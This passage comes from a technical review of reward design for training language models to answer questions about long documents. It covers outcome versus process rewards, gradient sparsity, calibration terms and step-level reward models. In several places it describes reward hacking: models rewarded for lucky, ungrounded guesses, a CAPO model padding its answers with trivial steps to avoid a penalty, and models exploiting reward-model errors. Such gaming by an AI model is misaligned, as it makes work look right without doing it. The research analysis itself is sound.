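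KeyChain also makes one kind of guessing nearly useless. A model that doesn't follow the chain doesn't know which question to answer, so its a_u is close to zero. After finding the question, though, a model can still answer from memory or from half of the evidence. Wang and colleagues describe the trained model as planning, retrieving, reasoning and rechecking, and illustrate this with sample responses. They measured accuracy but not whether the passages supported the answers.

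Other researchers have had much less success with outcome rewards, but they ran them as baselines for their own process rewards and so had little incentive to get the most out of them. Gao and Marttinen (2026) trained three models this way in *MAVEN*, and LongBench v2 scores went from 29.9 to 32.0, 38.0 to 38.8, and 43.7 to 43.5. Chen and colleagues also trained three models this way. One gained 2 points on LongBench v2 and the others lost about half a point.

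*Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the punishment of partly correct rollouts, but it also reports an outcome-only baseline on six models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved most, rising from 46.8 to 60.9 on FRAMES and from 37.3 to 42.1 on LongBench v2. At the other extreme, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed at 69.7 on FRAMES and fell from 48.3 to 44.5 on LongBench v2.

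In these twelve comparisons, the LongBench v2 score rose seven times and fell five times, with an average gain of 0.7 points. LongBench v2 has 503 questions, so a single score has a sampling error of about two points.

The contrast with LoongRL has several possible causes. Outcome rewards seem to help most on multi-hop questions like those used in training, and LongBench v2 covers very different material, including code and long dialogues. The models and checkers also differ. None of this shows that the baseline models had learned to guess, since a model that learned very little would produce the same flat scores.

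### Choosing questions that are hard to guess

Trainers can reduce guessing without scoring the process by choosing questions on which guesses rarely succeed. In the notation above, this lowers a_u.

Peng and colleagues generate questions from linked Wikipedia facts and discard any that a model can answer without the documents. This filter removes questions the model can answer from memory, but it is less effective against lucky guesses. A model that guesses once on a yes-or-no question will be wrong half the time, and the question then stays in the dataset. The filter also does not prevent guesses from partial evidence.

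To address partial evidence, Gao and Marttinen took 3,000 of their training questions from Chen and colleagues' data, keeping only those that can't be answered from a single passage. The other 6,000 came from the usual multi-hop datasets, with added distractors. Their models rewarded only for the final answer still barely improved on LongBench v2 after training on this mixture, so better questions weren't enough.

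Filtering by difficulty is more common, but it can keep questions that the model answers by guessing. Peng and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Thinking try each question eight times and kept those it got right two to six times, which cut the set from 14,577 questions to 2,012. The aim is to remove questions that are too easy or too hard. But if the model guessed at random, a yes-or-no question would pass this filter 93% of the time, and a four-option question 63% of the time. A middling success rate may mean that the model can partly solve the question, or that it is guessing.

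This matters less for Peng and colleagues, because they had already applied their check without documents and most of their questions have open-ended answers. The looser filter that Wang and colleagues use would keep 99% of questions where the model guesses evenly between two answers, since eight guesses are rarely all right or all wrong. They apply this filter to HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which both include some yes-or-no questions.

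Chen and colleagues tested the effect of question difficulty by removing questions that, according to a judge, the model already answered well with the full document. On LongBench v2, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.6 with no filter and 38.6 without the easy questions. Removing the hard questions instead gave 35.8.

The three-point gain amounts to about 15 questions. The model in this test was also rewarded for selecting the right passages, so the gain doesn't show that the filter would help outcome-only training. It doesn't show that the filter reduced guessing either, because removing easy questions could help by leaving more of the training for questions the model can still learn from. Harder questions also tend to have fewer grounded rollouts, and the correction against guessing is weakest when there are few of them.

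A more radical option is to replace the questions with a task that is almost impossible to guess. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove K paragraphs from a long document, shuffle them and train the model to put them back in order. There are K! possible orders, so a random guess has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being fully correct with eight paragraphs, but a 1 in 2 chance with only two.

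Xiao and colleagues' main reward also gives partial credit for each paragraph in the right place. A random order of K paragraphs puts one in its right place on average, so random answers earn an average of 1/K. For eight paragraphs this is 0.125, compared with 0.00002 if only a perfect order counted. They also tried this stricter reward, which guessing almost never earns. It did about as well as the main reward with Llama-3.1-8B but much worse with Qwen2.5-7B-1M, probably because full successes were too rare to learn from.

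Training on 30,000 documents with the method raised Qwen2.5-7B-1M's RULER score by nearly 10 points. Xiao and colleagues report moderate gains on LongBench v2, but their scores of 33.8 for Qwen and 30.4 for Llama are close to the 33.0 and 30.4 that Chen and colleagues measured for the same models without training.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model guess but rewards it for admitting that it is guessing. Zhang and colleagues have their model state its confidence with each answer, on a scale of labels that includes "low" and "very high", and convert the label to a number p between 0 and 1. Following earlier work by Damani and colleagues, they add a term based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Leaving out smaller rewards for format and note-taking, the total is

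$$R = Y + \lambda\,[1 - (Y - p)^2]$$

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight λ was 0.10 for the first 160 steps of training and 0.25 for the last 62.

If a guess has a 25% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of 0.25, the term in brackets is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375 when the guess is right and 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 when it is wrong. The average is 0.25 × 0.4375 + 0.75 × 0.9375 = 0.8125. If the model instead stated a confidence of 1, the average would be only 0.25. The Brier score is useful because, whatever the chance of being right, the model gets the highest average by stating that chance as its confidence.

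The total rewards look different, because the answer still counts for much more than the confidence. With λ at 0.25, the averages are:

| Response | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded answer, honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Guess, honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Guess, claiming certainty | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| No real attempt, honest | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

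The calibration reward gives the model a reason to label its guesses but not to stop making them, because a guess with honestly stated confidence earns more than an overconfident one and also more than declining to answer. In general, a guess that succeeds with probability g earns more than declining whenever λ is less than 1/(1 − g). For a guess with a 25% chance of being right, λ would have to exceed 1.33 for declining to earn more.

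The calibration term can still help separate guesses from grounded answers. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but four are guesses for which the model honestly states low confidence, and four are grounded answers with a stated confidence of 0.95. An outcome reward gives all eight an advantage of zero. With the calibration term, the guesses get a reward of 1.11 and the grounded answers get 1.25, so their advantages become −1 and +1. This works only if the model's confidence depends on whether it found the evidence, because a correct answer recalled from memory with the same 0.95 confidence would also get 1.25.

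The confidence labels were only partly reliable. Zhang and colleagues report that the model at first learned to mark its wrong answers as low confidence, but late in training it did so for only 30% to 40% of them. Agreement between confidence and correctness improved mainly because the model became more confident about its correct answers. The extra term didn't seem to hurt accuracy, which was 66.9% with it and 66.3% without it.

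The system also used the labels to decide when to return to an earlier note and try again, which it did when confidence was low. Retrying added 12.5 points for the model trained only on worked examples, but just 1 point after reinforcement learning, when many of the remaining errors were made confidently.

One of their sample transcripts shows that a model's stated confidence can be only loosely related to its evidence. The model was asked where Josiah, a character in the novel *Beyond the Rocks*, travels after his health improves. It first answered New York, which was wrong, with low confidence. On its second try it answered Paris, which was correct, with very high confidence. It had found a passage about Paris early on, but just before the final answer it was still considering England and speculating about what answer a quiz writer would want. The stated confidence doesn't reflect that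 hesitation, but the calibration term would still reward the high confidence because the answer was right.

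## Why finding the evidence gets so little learning signal

Outcome rewards would have a serious drawback even if guesses never succeeded, because they give no credit for partial progress. If a question needs four passages, a rollout that finds three and then fails gets the same reward of 0 as one that finds none. Researchers call such a reward sparse because the model rarely receives it and it carries little information about which actions helped.

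If the problem is that training rewards successful guesses, guessing may become more common during training, whereas if the problem is sparsity, the model's search for evidence fails to improve. Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that sparsity is the problem. Their argument works for an idealized model, but it does not prove their claim that outcome rewards make learning to find evidence intractable.

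### Selecting passages and answering

The analysis builds on the two-step task from the first section. One part of the model selects a set Z of chunks from the document X for the question Q, and another writes the answer y:

$$\pi(y, Z \mid X, Q) = \pi^{\text{gnd}}(Z \mid X, Q)\cdot \pi^{\text{ans}}(y \mid X, Q, Z)$$

For each chunk c_j, the selecting part has a logit s_j, an adjustable number that controls the probability p_j that the model selects that chunk. The variable z_j is 1 in rollouts where the model selects the chunk and 0 in the others. G is the set of chunks needed to answer the question.

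Assumption 1 describes the average answer reward for a given selection:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}} \mid Z] = \mu_0 + f(Z \cap G)$$

The reward depends only on which of the needed chunks the model has selected. The constant μ₀ is the reward the model gets without any of them, for example by guessing. The function f is the reward that the selected needed chunks add, and selecting another needed chunk never lowers it. In the simplest case, f is a fixed amount δ when the model has selected every needed chunk and zero otherwise.

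### Why the signal vanishes

Training changes s_j according to the gradient of the expected reward, which is how fast the reward rises as s_j rises. A standard result in reinforcement learning makes this gradient equal to the covariance between the reward and z_j. It is positive if rollouts that select the chunk score better than rollouts that don't. Since z_j is either 0 or 1, the covariance is

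$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0]\big)$$

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) measures how much the selection varies between rollouts. It is zero if the model always or never selects the chunk, because then there is nothing to compare. The difference in the brackets is what the model gains by selecting the chunk.

A needed chunk often brings no gain unless the model has also selected the others. Chen and colleagues write E_j for the event that the rest of the selection makes chunk c_j useful, and δ̄_j for the most that c_j can add. Proposition 1 is then

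$$0 \le \nabla_{s_j}\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}] \le p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar{\delta}_j\,\Pr(E_j)$$

If the model rarely finds the other passages, Pr(E_j) is tiny and so is the gradient.

Proposition 2 adds a direct reward of α_k for each needed chunk c_k that the model selects. The gradient for chunk c_j then changes by

$$\alpha_j\,p_j(1-p_j) + \sum_{k \ne j}\alpha_k\,\text{Cov}(z_k, z_j)$$

The first term doesn't contain Pr(E_j), so the model gets credit for selecting a needed passage whether or not it has found the rest. The sum at the end is positive if the model tends to select needed passages together and negative if selecting one makes it less likely to select the others.

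Suppose a question needs four passages, and the model selects each independently with probability 0.2. The answer earns 1 if the model has all four and 0 otherwise. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of having the other three passages is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the gradient for one passage is 0.16 × 0.008 = 0.00128. A direct reward of 0.25 per passage adds 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, about 31 times as much.

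The answer-only gradient depends heavily on how many passages the question needs and how often the model already finds them:

| Passages needed | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.00128 | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| 8 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

With four passages and p at 0.8, the answer reward alone gives a signal of 0.082, more than the 0.04 from the direct reward. So the direct reward matters most early in training or on hard questions. It doesn't help much with a passage that the model almost never selects, because its signal also contains the factor p(1 − p). If p is 0.001, a direct reward of 0.25 adds only about 0.00025.

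Each extra passage needed multiplies the answer-only gradient by p, so the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of passages. Document length matters only if it makes each passage harder to find. In the abstract on the ICLR website, Chen and colleagues say that gradients vanish exponentially. In the full paper, where they allow selections to depend on each other, they say only that the vanishing is significant.

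The result also holds for GRPO if we ignore clipping and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation would roughly triple the effect of a single success in a group of eight, but it would also increase the effect of a direct reward.

### Groups with nothing to compare

In the example above, the model finds all four passages in 0.16% of rollouts. If it never guesses the answer correctly without them, only 1.3% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. Chen and colleagues trained on 46,000 questions for one pass. If every question were like this one, fewer than 600 groups would produce any update at the model's starting success rate.

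*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, argues that the number of such empty groups matters more than the average size of the gradient. Its remedy replaces the group's mean with a fixed threshold, so that every right answer gets +1, every wrong one gets −1, and every group produces an update.

This would help only a little with the four-passage question. Changing the baseline doesn't change which selections go with higher rewards. The average gradient for a passage only doubles, from 0.00128 to 0.00256, because the rewards are now twice as far apart. In a group of eight failures, a rollout that found three passages gets the same −1 as one that found none.

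### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem can explain why search does not improve, but not why guessing becomes more common. Reward from guesses enters as the constant μ₀, which is the same whatever the model selects, so it has zero covariance with z_j and drops out of the gradient.

Guessing still matters indirectly, because a reward can't exceed 1. If guesses succeed 25% of the time and complete evidence raises this to 80%, δ is 0.55 and the gradient in the example falls to 0.0007. Guesses also add noise, because some succeed and others fail. It would take about 60,000 rollouts for the average push to be one standard error above zero, compared with about two dozen with the direct reward of 0.25 per passage.

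In practice μ₀ is probably not constant. A distractor can lead the model to a wrong answer, or to a right one by accident, as in the MrBeast case. Assumption 1 excludes both, since it lets only needed chunks affect the reward. If selections are also independent, the answer reward has no average effect on whether the model selects distractors, although avoiding them is much of what makes long documents difficult.

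The assumption that partial evidence helps little matters even more. If each of the four passages separately added 0.25 to the chance of a right answer, the answer-only gradient would be 0.04, the same as the direct reward gives. In a mixed case, where each passage adds 0.1 and completing the set adds another 0.6, the gradient would be 0.0168, thirteen times the all-or-nothing figure. Once every passage helps by itself, Pr(E_j) equals 1 and Proposition 1 no longer implies that the gradient is small.

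One of Chen and colleagues' training questions suggests that partial evidence can be very useful. The question is why the Mehrikans, a people in a novel, disappeared despite winning a naval war, and four chunks are listed as necessary to answer it. One describes the victory, which the question already mentions. Another gives the cause of the war. A third describes how the climate and nervous diseases cut the population from 90 million to under 12 million, and the fourth mentions the climate again. A model could answer most of the question using only the chunk about the population.

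Other questions do need several passages, and finding all of them is harder than finding one. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested search programs on questions about 609 news articles, where each question required two to four facts. The programs were far more reliable at finding any relevant passage than at finding every required one. These programs were separate from the model, but a model reading its own context has similar difficulty finding the full set. Gao and Marttinen encounter this problem when they score passages one at a time, because a passage that is useful only in combination with others gets almost no credit if the model finds it first.

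The independence assumption is the weakest part of the proof. The formula for selections allows them to depend on each other, but the bound requires that selecting one needed passage does not make the others more likely. Suppose the model selects all four needed passages with probability 0.2 and otherwise selects none of them. The bound would be 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, but the true gradient is 0.16, which is five times the bound and 125 times the figure for independent selection.

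Real searches are probably in between. In the bond question, passages 128 and 129 are neighbors, so a model that finds one will often read the other. In a multi-hop question, the first passage may name the person or company to look for next. But if a model stops looking once it finds a plausible passage, selecting one passage makes it less likely to select the others, and the gradient for a needed passage could even be negative.

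The separation into two parts is also artificial. A language model uses the same weights for every question, rather than a separate logit for each passage of each document, so what it learns about searching on easy questions can help it on hard ones.

This may be why outcome rewards worked so well for Wang and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model initially answered about half of the questions correctly. If half of its attempts at a four-passage question had found everything, p would be about 0.84 and the gradient about 0.08, more than 60 times the figure in the example. Some of the right answers were surely guesses, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the model could clearly learn from the answer alone on those questions.

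### When recall stalls

Chen and colleagues also have direct evidence from training. Their model lists the identifiers of useful chunks before it answers, and recall is the share of the reference chunks on that list. When they rewarded only the answer, recall and the reward soon leveled off, but both kept rising when they also rewarded the selection of chunks.

One experiment compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-1M. Rewarding only the chunks produced high recall and a quick early gain on LongBench v2, but the gain later faded and the model's answers in training didn't improve. When only the answer was rewarded, recall stagnated. Combining the two rewards worked best, which is good evidence that the chunk reward provides a learning signal that the answer reward lacks.

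It is less clear that vanishing gradients caused the plateau. The model can still read the whole document when it answers, so it can use a passage without listing it. Recall could therefore stall because an answer-only reward gives no credit for a complete list. Assumption 1 rules this out by making the reward depend only on the listed chunks.

The shape of the learning curve also doesn't quite fit this explanation. For four independent passages, the all-or-nothing gradient is p⁴(1 − p), which grows until p reaches 0.8, so learning should start slowly and then speed up. An early plateau makes more sense if the training set mixes easy and hard questions, so that the model soon learns what it can from the easier ones and gets almost no signal from the rest.

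Guan and colleagues measured the evidence more directly, by having a judge score the quoted passages throughout training. The model trained with an outcome reward scored consistently lower than the one trained with an evidence reward. Some of this gap is expected, since the evidence reward came from a similar judge.

*InfoMem* (2026) studies models that read a long text in chunks and keep a running memory. Outcome-only GRPO improved their scores on three benchmarks but lowered the score on the fourth, a retrieval test with eight hidden items, to below the starting model's. Sparsity alone would explain a lack of progress but not a decline, so it is more likely that training strengthened habits that helped on other questions and hurt on this test.

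### Is finding the evidence really the hard part?

The argument for rewarding evidence also depends on models failing mainly because they don't find it. Guan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on MuSiQue. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extract the relevant evidence and gave it to the smaller model. The smaller model scored 63.0% with this evidence, compared with 45.0% without it in their main results.

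They also tried to improve the model's own evidence. For each question, the model produced three alternative sets of quotations and reasoned from them, forming a small tree of possible responses. A scorer picked the most promising branch. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points when the scorer picked evidence by its similarity to the question, by 9 with a language model as the judge, and by 11 with a stronger judge. Judging the reasoning instead brought no improvement, and judging it in addition to the evidence made the results slightly worse. They concluded that extracting evidence is the decisive bottleneck.

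The 63.0% figure probably overstates the value of good search, because Gemini had seen the correct answer when it chose the evidence. A model that knows the answer can look for passages that state it and leave out any that suggest other answers. If a document mentions three possible birthplaces, the extract may contain only the right one, which leaves the smaller model much less reasoning to do.

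If Gemini's extracts replaced the document, they also made the input much shorter, and some of the 18-point gain came from that rather than from better evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded short problems with irrelevant text and checked whether models could still recite the original wording. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The size of the effect depends on the model. With up to 30,000 blank spaces as padding, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks.

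The result for reasoning is also weak, because 96.5% of the reasoning paths sampled with the evidence fixed had the same logic and conclusion. This left the judge with almost no real alternatives, and when all three samples contain the same mistake, choosing among them can't correct it. The experiment shows that resampling the reasoning doesn't help this model, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning is good.

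Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that most of the model's errors had causes other than poor evidence. The model missed 55% of the questions without help and 37% with the supplied evidence, so better evidence fixed about a third of its errors. In their own analysis of LongBench v2, which used a different version of the model, Guan and colleagues found slightly more reasoning errors than evidence errors.

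Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, ran a cleaner version of the comparison. Xia gave models the same questions with no evidence, with the whole document, and with only the passages that annotations marked as necessary. No model that had seen the answers picked the passages. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answer:

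| Model | Questions | No evidence | Whole document | Marked passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | HotpotQA | 24.1 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 30.1 | 68.9 | 79.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | HotpotQA | 29.1 | 66.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Synthetic | 0.0 | 53.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Synthetic | 0.8 | 52.6 | 99.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | Synthetic | 0.0 | 51.4 | 99.0 |

On HotpotQA, isolating the evidence added only 3 to 12 points, and the models still fell more than 20 points short of a perfect score. On the synthetic documents, it added 37 to 48 points. Models given the whole synthetic document got between 79% and nearly all of the benefit of isolated evidence at 4,000 tokens, but only about 16% at 32,000 tokens. Isolating the passages also shortens the input, so the gain from doing so reflects both the difficulty of finding evidence and the effect of length that Du, Tian and colleagues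 describe.

### Right entities, missing connections

Peng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Guan and colleagues. They measured how much of the correct reasoning appeared in Qwen3-4B's wrong rollouts on FRAMES. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct reasoning as a chain of triplets, each linking two entities by a relation. For example, one triplet links DeMar DeRozan to the San Antonio Spurs by "played for", and the next links the Spurs to the Western Conference by "competed in".

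Entity coverage is the share of the chain's entities that appear in the rollout. Triplet coverage is the share of the chain's links that a judge finds correctly stated in the rollout. A rollout that mentions DeRozan, the Spurs and the Western Conference but never connects them would have full entity coverage and no triplet coverage.

Entity coverage was much higher than triplet coverage. Both tended to be higher on questions that the model answered correctly more often, and both were above average on questions it answered correctly about half the time. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model is good at finding information but has more trouble assembling it into a strict chain. They call rollouts that fail this way "almost-there" rollouts, and they base their training method on not penalizing the correct steps in them.

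Part of the gap between entity coverage and triplet coverage follows from their definitions, since a triplet requires both of its entities as well as the relation. If a rollout mentions each entity independently with probability 0.8, it mentions both entities in a pair 64% of the time. Triplet coverage would then be lower than entity coverage even if the model always connected the entities correctly.

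A model can also name an entity without finding the evidence. For example, the question may name DeRozan, and the model may remember that he played for the Spurs. A missing link can mean that the model never found the passage stating it, which is a failure of search rather than reasoning. The test also probably makes finding information look easy, because Peng and colleagues supply the relevant Wikipedia pages for each FRAMES question to reduce the role of retrieval.

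*DocScope* (2026) identifies a step between these two, extracting facts, as the main bottleneck. It gave four models the right pages of a long document, then the locations of the relevant regions on those pages, and finally the facts in those regions. Supplying the facts helped most. A model given the right page can still misread a table on it. But supplying the facts also removes some of the reasoning, because someone has already decided which facts matter.

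These studies use different models and documents, so their findings can differ without contradicting each other. A small model given a few relevant pages may fail mostly at connecting facts, while a larger model may fail mostly at finding those facts among a hundred thousand tokens of distractors.

The calculation in Proposition 1 also shows why the disagreement matters for training. Suppose a model finds the evidence with probability 0.3 and then reasons correctly with probability 0.8, so it succeeds 24% of the time. The answer-only gradient is 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168 for finding and 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048 for reasoning. The outcome reward already gives the weaker skill the larger gradient, but both gradients become tiny when overall success is rare. A process reward can provide a much stronger signal, but its designers have to decide in advance which skill to reward. If they reward finding passages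 when the model mainly struggles to connect them, most of the extra signal trains a skill it already has.

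## Process rewards and how credit is divided among steps

Designing a process reward involves choosing where the score comes from and, separately, which tokens it affects. The score could come from a human annotator, another language model or a list of the right passages. Trainers can add the score to the answer reward, so that every token in the rollout shares one total, or they can give different steps different values.

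A method can give different steps different values and still reward ungrounded correct answers in full, as Peng and colleagues' method does.

### One total or separate values

In the first section's group of eight rollouts, four are correct and four are wrong. One of the correct rollouts quotes the passage on MrBeast, and one of the wrong rollouts quotes the right passage but miscounts. Suppose the other three wrong rollouts quote irrelevant passages, and a quotation scores 1 if it is the right one and 0 otherwise.

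If the trainers add this score to the answer reward, the totals are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the three grounded answers get an advantage of +1.15 and the three worst rollouts get −1.15. The MrBeast rollout and the one that miscounts both get an advantage of zero.

The trainers could instead compare quotations only with quotations and answers only with answers. Each set of scores then has four ones and four zeros, so every advantage is +1 or −1:

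| Tokens | Answer reward only | One total | Separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrBeast rollout, quotation | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| MrBeast rollout, answer | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Miscounting rollout, quotation | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Miscounting rollout, answer | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Separate values reward the good quotation and penalize the bad one, which a single total can't do. In this group, the single total does stop training from reinforcing the MrBeast rollout, but that depends on how the other rollouts score. If only two rollouts were right, one grounded and one about MrBeast, and the other six scored 0, the MrBeast rollout would still get +0.90.

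The scores can come from human labels, a judge, or gold passages, which are the right passages supplied with the questions. They can also come from sampled continuations, where a model finishes the response several times from a given step, or from a frozen verifier, a fixed model whose probabilities show how much a passage helps.

These sources don't all measure the same thing. In the bond question, a response might accurately quote passage 130, which gives the payment dates. A judge looking for mistakes would find none, but the quotation would count as wrong under a list of gold passages, and continuations would probably succeed just as often without it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, warns against treating such quantities as one thing called credit. To measure a step's effect on the result, researchers would have to return to the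 same point, substitute a different step and compare the outcomes. Zhang regards scores from judges and process reward models as proxies unless someone has checked them against such a comparison.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning in mathematics

Researchers first tested process rewards for language models on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each version of the model, human annotators checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers.

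In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get 12, the correct answer.

At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and either took a majority vote or let a reward model choose among them:

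| Training | Chosen by | Faulty reasoning among correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards only | Vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then answer rewards | Vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Answer rewards only | Reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions, then answer rewards | Reward model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions, then process rewards | Reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

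With voting, the model trained only on answer rewards got about as many problems wrong as the one trained on human solutions, but more of its correct answers contained faulty steps. This doesn't show that answer rewards caused the faults, because Uesato and colleagues don't report the rate of faulty reasoning before training, and the comparison model had learned from about 7,000 human-written solutions. Adding answer rewards after training on human solutions hardly changed the rate. The figures are also noisy, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to agree on a fault and 31.7% if one were enough.

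The process rewards came from a process reward model, a model trained to score the steps of a response. It learned from 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model, using only whether each solution ended in the right answer. To their surprise, this second model's scores for individual steps matched the annotators' labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Their explanation is that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer.

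This probably works less well for questions about documents. Uesato and colleagues note that in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, so a right answer is good evidence that the steps were right too. On a four-option question about a document, a model can guess without reading and still be right a quarter of the time. Uesato and colleagues also mention that the process matters in itself in question answering, because users can't easily rely on an answer without seeing its sources.

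In 2023 Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. This time process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision, and their best model solved 78% of a representative subset of the problems. They also released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps.

### Step scores without human labels

Human step labels are expensive. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that earlier work relied on hired experts, which is hard to scale. Long documents add to the labor. A 100,000-token document has about 75,000 words, so an annotator reading 250 words a minute would need five hours to read it before judging any steps.

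*MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual substitute. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the proportion of continuations that reach the right answer. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses eight continuations per step in one of its baselines, so a step with six correct continuations scores 0.75. A tree search can make this more efficient by choosing which steps to continue from.

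For a question about a document, this score could be misleading. After quoting the passage on MrBeast, the model still has the whole document and may find the Indian channel in a later step, so the bad quotation could score well. On a question with four options, a useless step would still score about 0.25 through guessing. The score also takes a lot of compute, because scoring ten steps in each of eight rollouts would require 640 continuations per question.

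Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid sampling continuations. They train a process reward model using only the correctness of final answers, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is right only if every step is right. The model estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t. A weighted average then combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole solution:

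$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training pushes this prediction towards 1 if the final answer was wrong and towards 0 if it was right. The weights favor the steps with the highest estimates, and more strongly when α is smaller. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the prediction is 0.52 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. Using only the highest estimate would follow the principle exactly, but when Jia and colleagues tried this, the model gave meaningful scores only at the last step.

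Jia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. The best competing method trained without human step labels averaged 38.1, though it did better on the two hardest of the four problem sets. Jia and colleagues didn't use their model as a reward in reinforcement learning, which they consider an open problem because the model being trained might exploit the reward model's errors.

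Their method handles ungrounded correct answers particularly badly because it treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes reach right answers through flawed reasoning, which breaks this assumption. In one test, they built the labels for whole solutions from human step labels, so that a lucky solution counted as wrong. The method then performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the step labels. For questions about documents, labels based on final answers could be much less accurate. In the second section's example, where a model solves a fifth of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, half of the solutions labeled as free of errors would be guesses.

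### Penalizing wrong steps in right answers

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, skip the training of a reward model and use an ordinary language model as the judge. It reads a mathematical solution and lists all the wrong steps in one pass. In the main experiments it did this four times per solution, and a vote settled which steps counted as wrong. The reward for each token is then

$$R_t = 2r - e_t$$

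where r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and e_t is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step and 0 otherwise. Tokens in a right answer get +2, or +1 if they are in a wrong step. Tokens in a wrong answer get 0, or −1 if they are in a wrong step.

A token's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the mean over all tokens in the group. If half of the tokens come from right answers, the mean is at most 1, so a wrong step in a right answer still has an advantage of zero or more. If 90% come from right answers and few steps are wrong, the mean is close to 1.8 and the same step gets a negative advantage. The method therefore discourages faulty reasoning in right answers mainly once the model is good at the task. This fits Xie and colleagues' observation that the process signal matters most late in training.

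With Qwen2.5-7B, the new method averaged 34.8 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.2 for GRPO. On three general reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 40.8, compared with 41.0 for GRPO. Xie and colleagues also varied the penalty for wrong steps on a smaller model. The average score was 28.8 with a penalty of 0.1, 29.4 with 1, 28.5 with 2 and 27.4 with 5.

When the penalty was too high, the model avoided it by writing long series of simple, correct steps. Its rewards per token rose while its accuracy fell. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of the same risk with trained process reward models, whose systematic errors a model can learn to exploit.

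Using this approach on long documents would require a different judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models has focused on formal reasoning, where a judge can check each step by logic. When a model retrieves passages, the judge also has to check that they support the step. A judge could spot the MrBeast error from the question and the quotation alone, but it would need the document to notice that the model had missed a relevant passage.

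### Five methods for long documents

Five recent methods apply process rewards to questions about long documents. One of them, *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a frozen verifier to score the passages that a model quotes while it reasons.

| Method | Source of the process score | What receives a score | Where the score is applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongRLVR (Chen and colleagues) | Gold passages | The list of selected chunks | One total for the rollout |
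| EAPO (Guan and colleagues) | Judge | The quoted evidence | One total for the rollout |
| LongR (Yu and colleagues) | Frozen verifier | Each quotation, then averaged | One total for the rollout |
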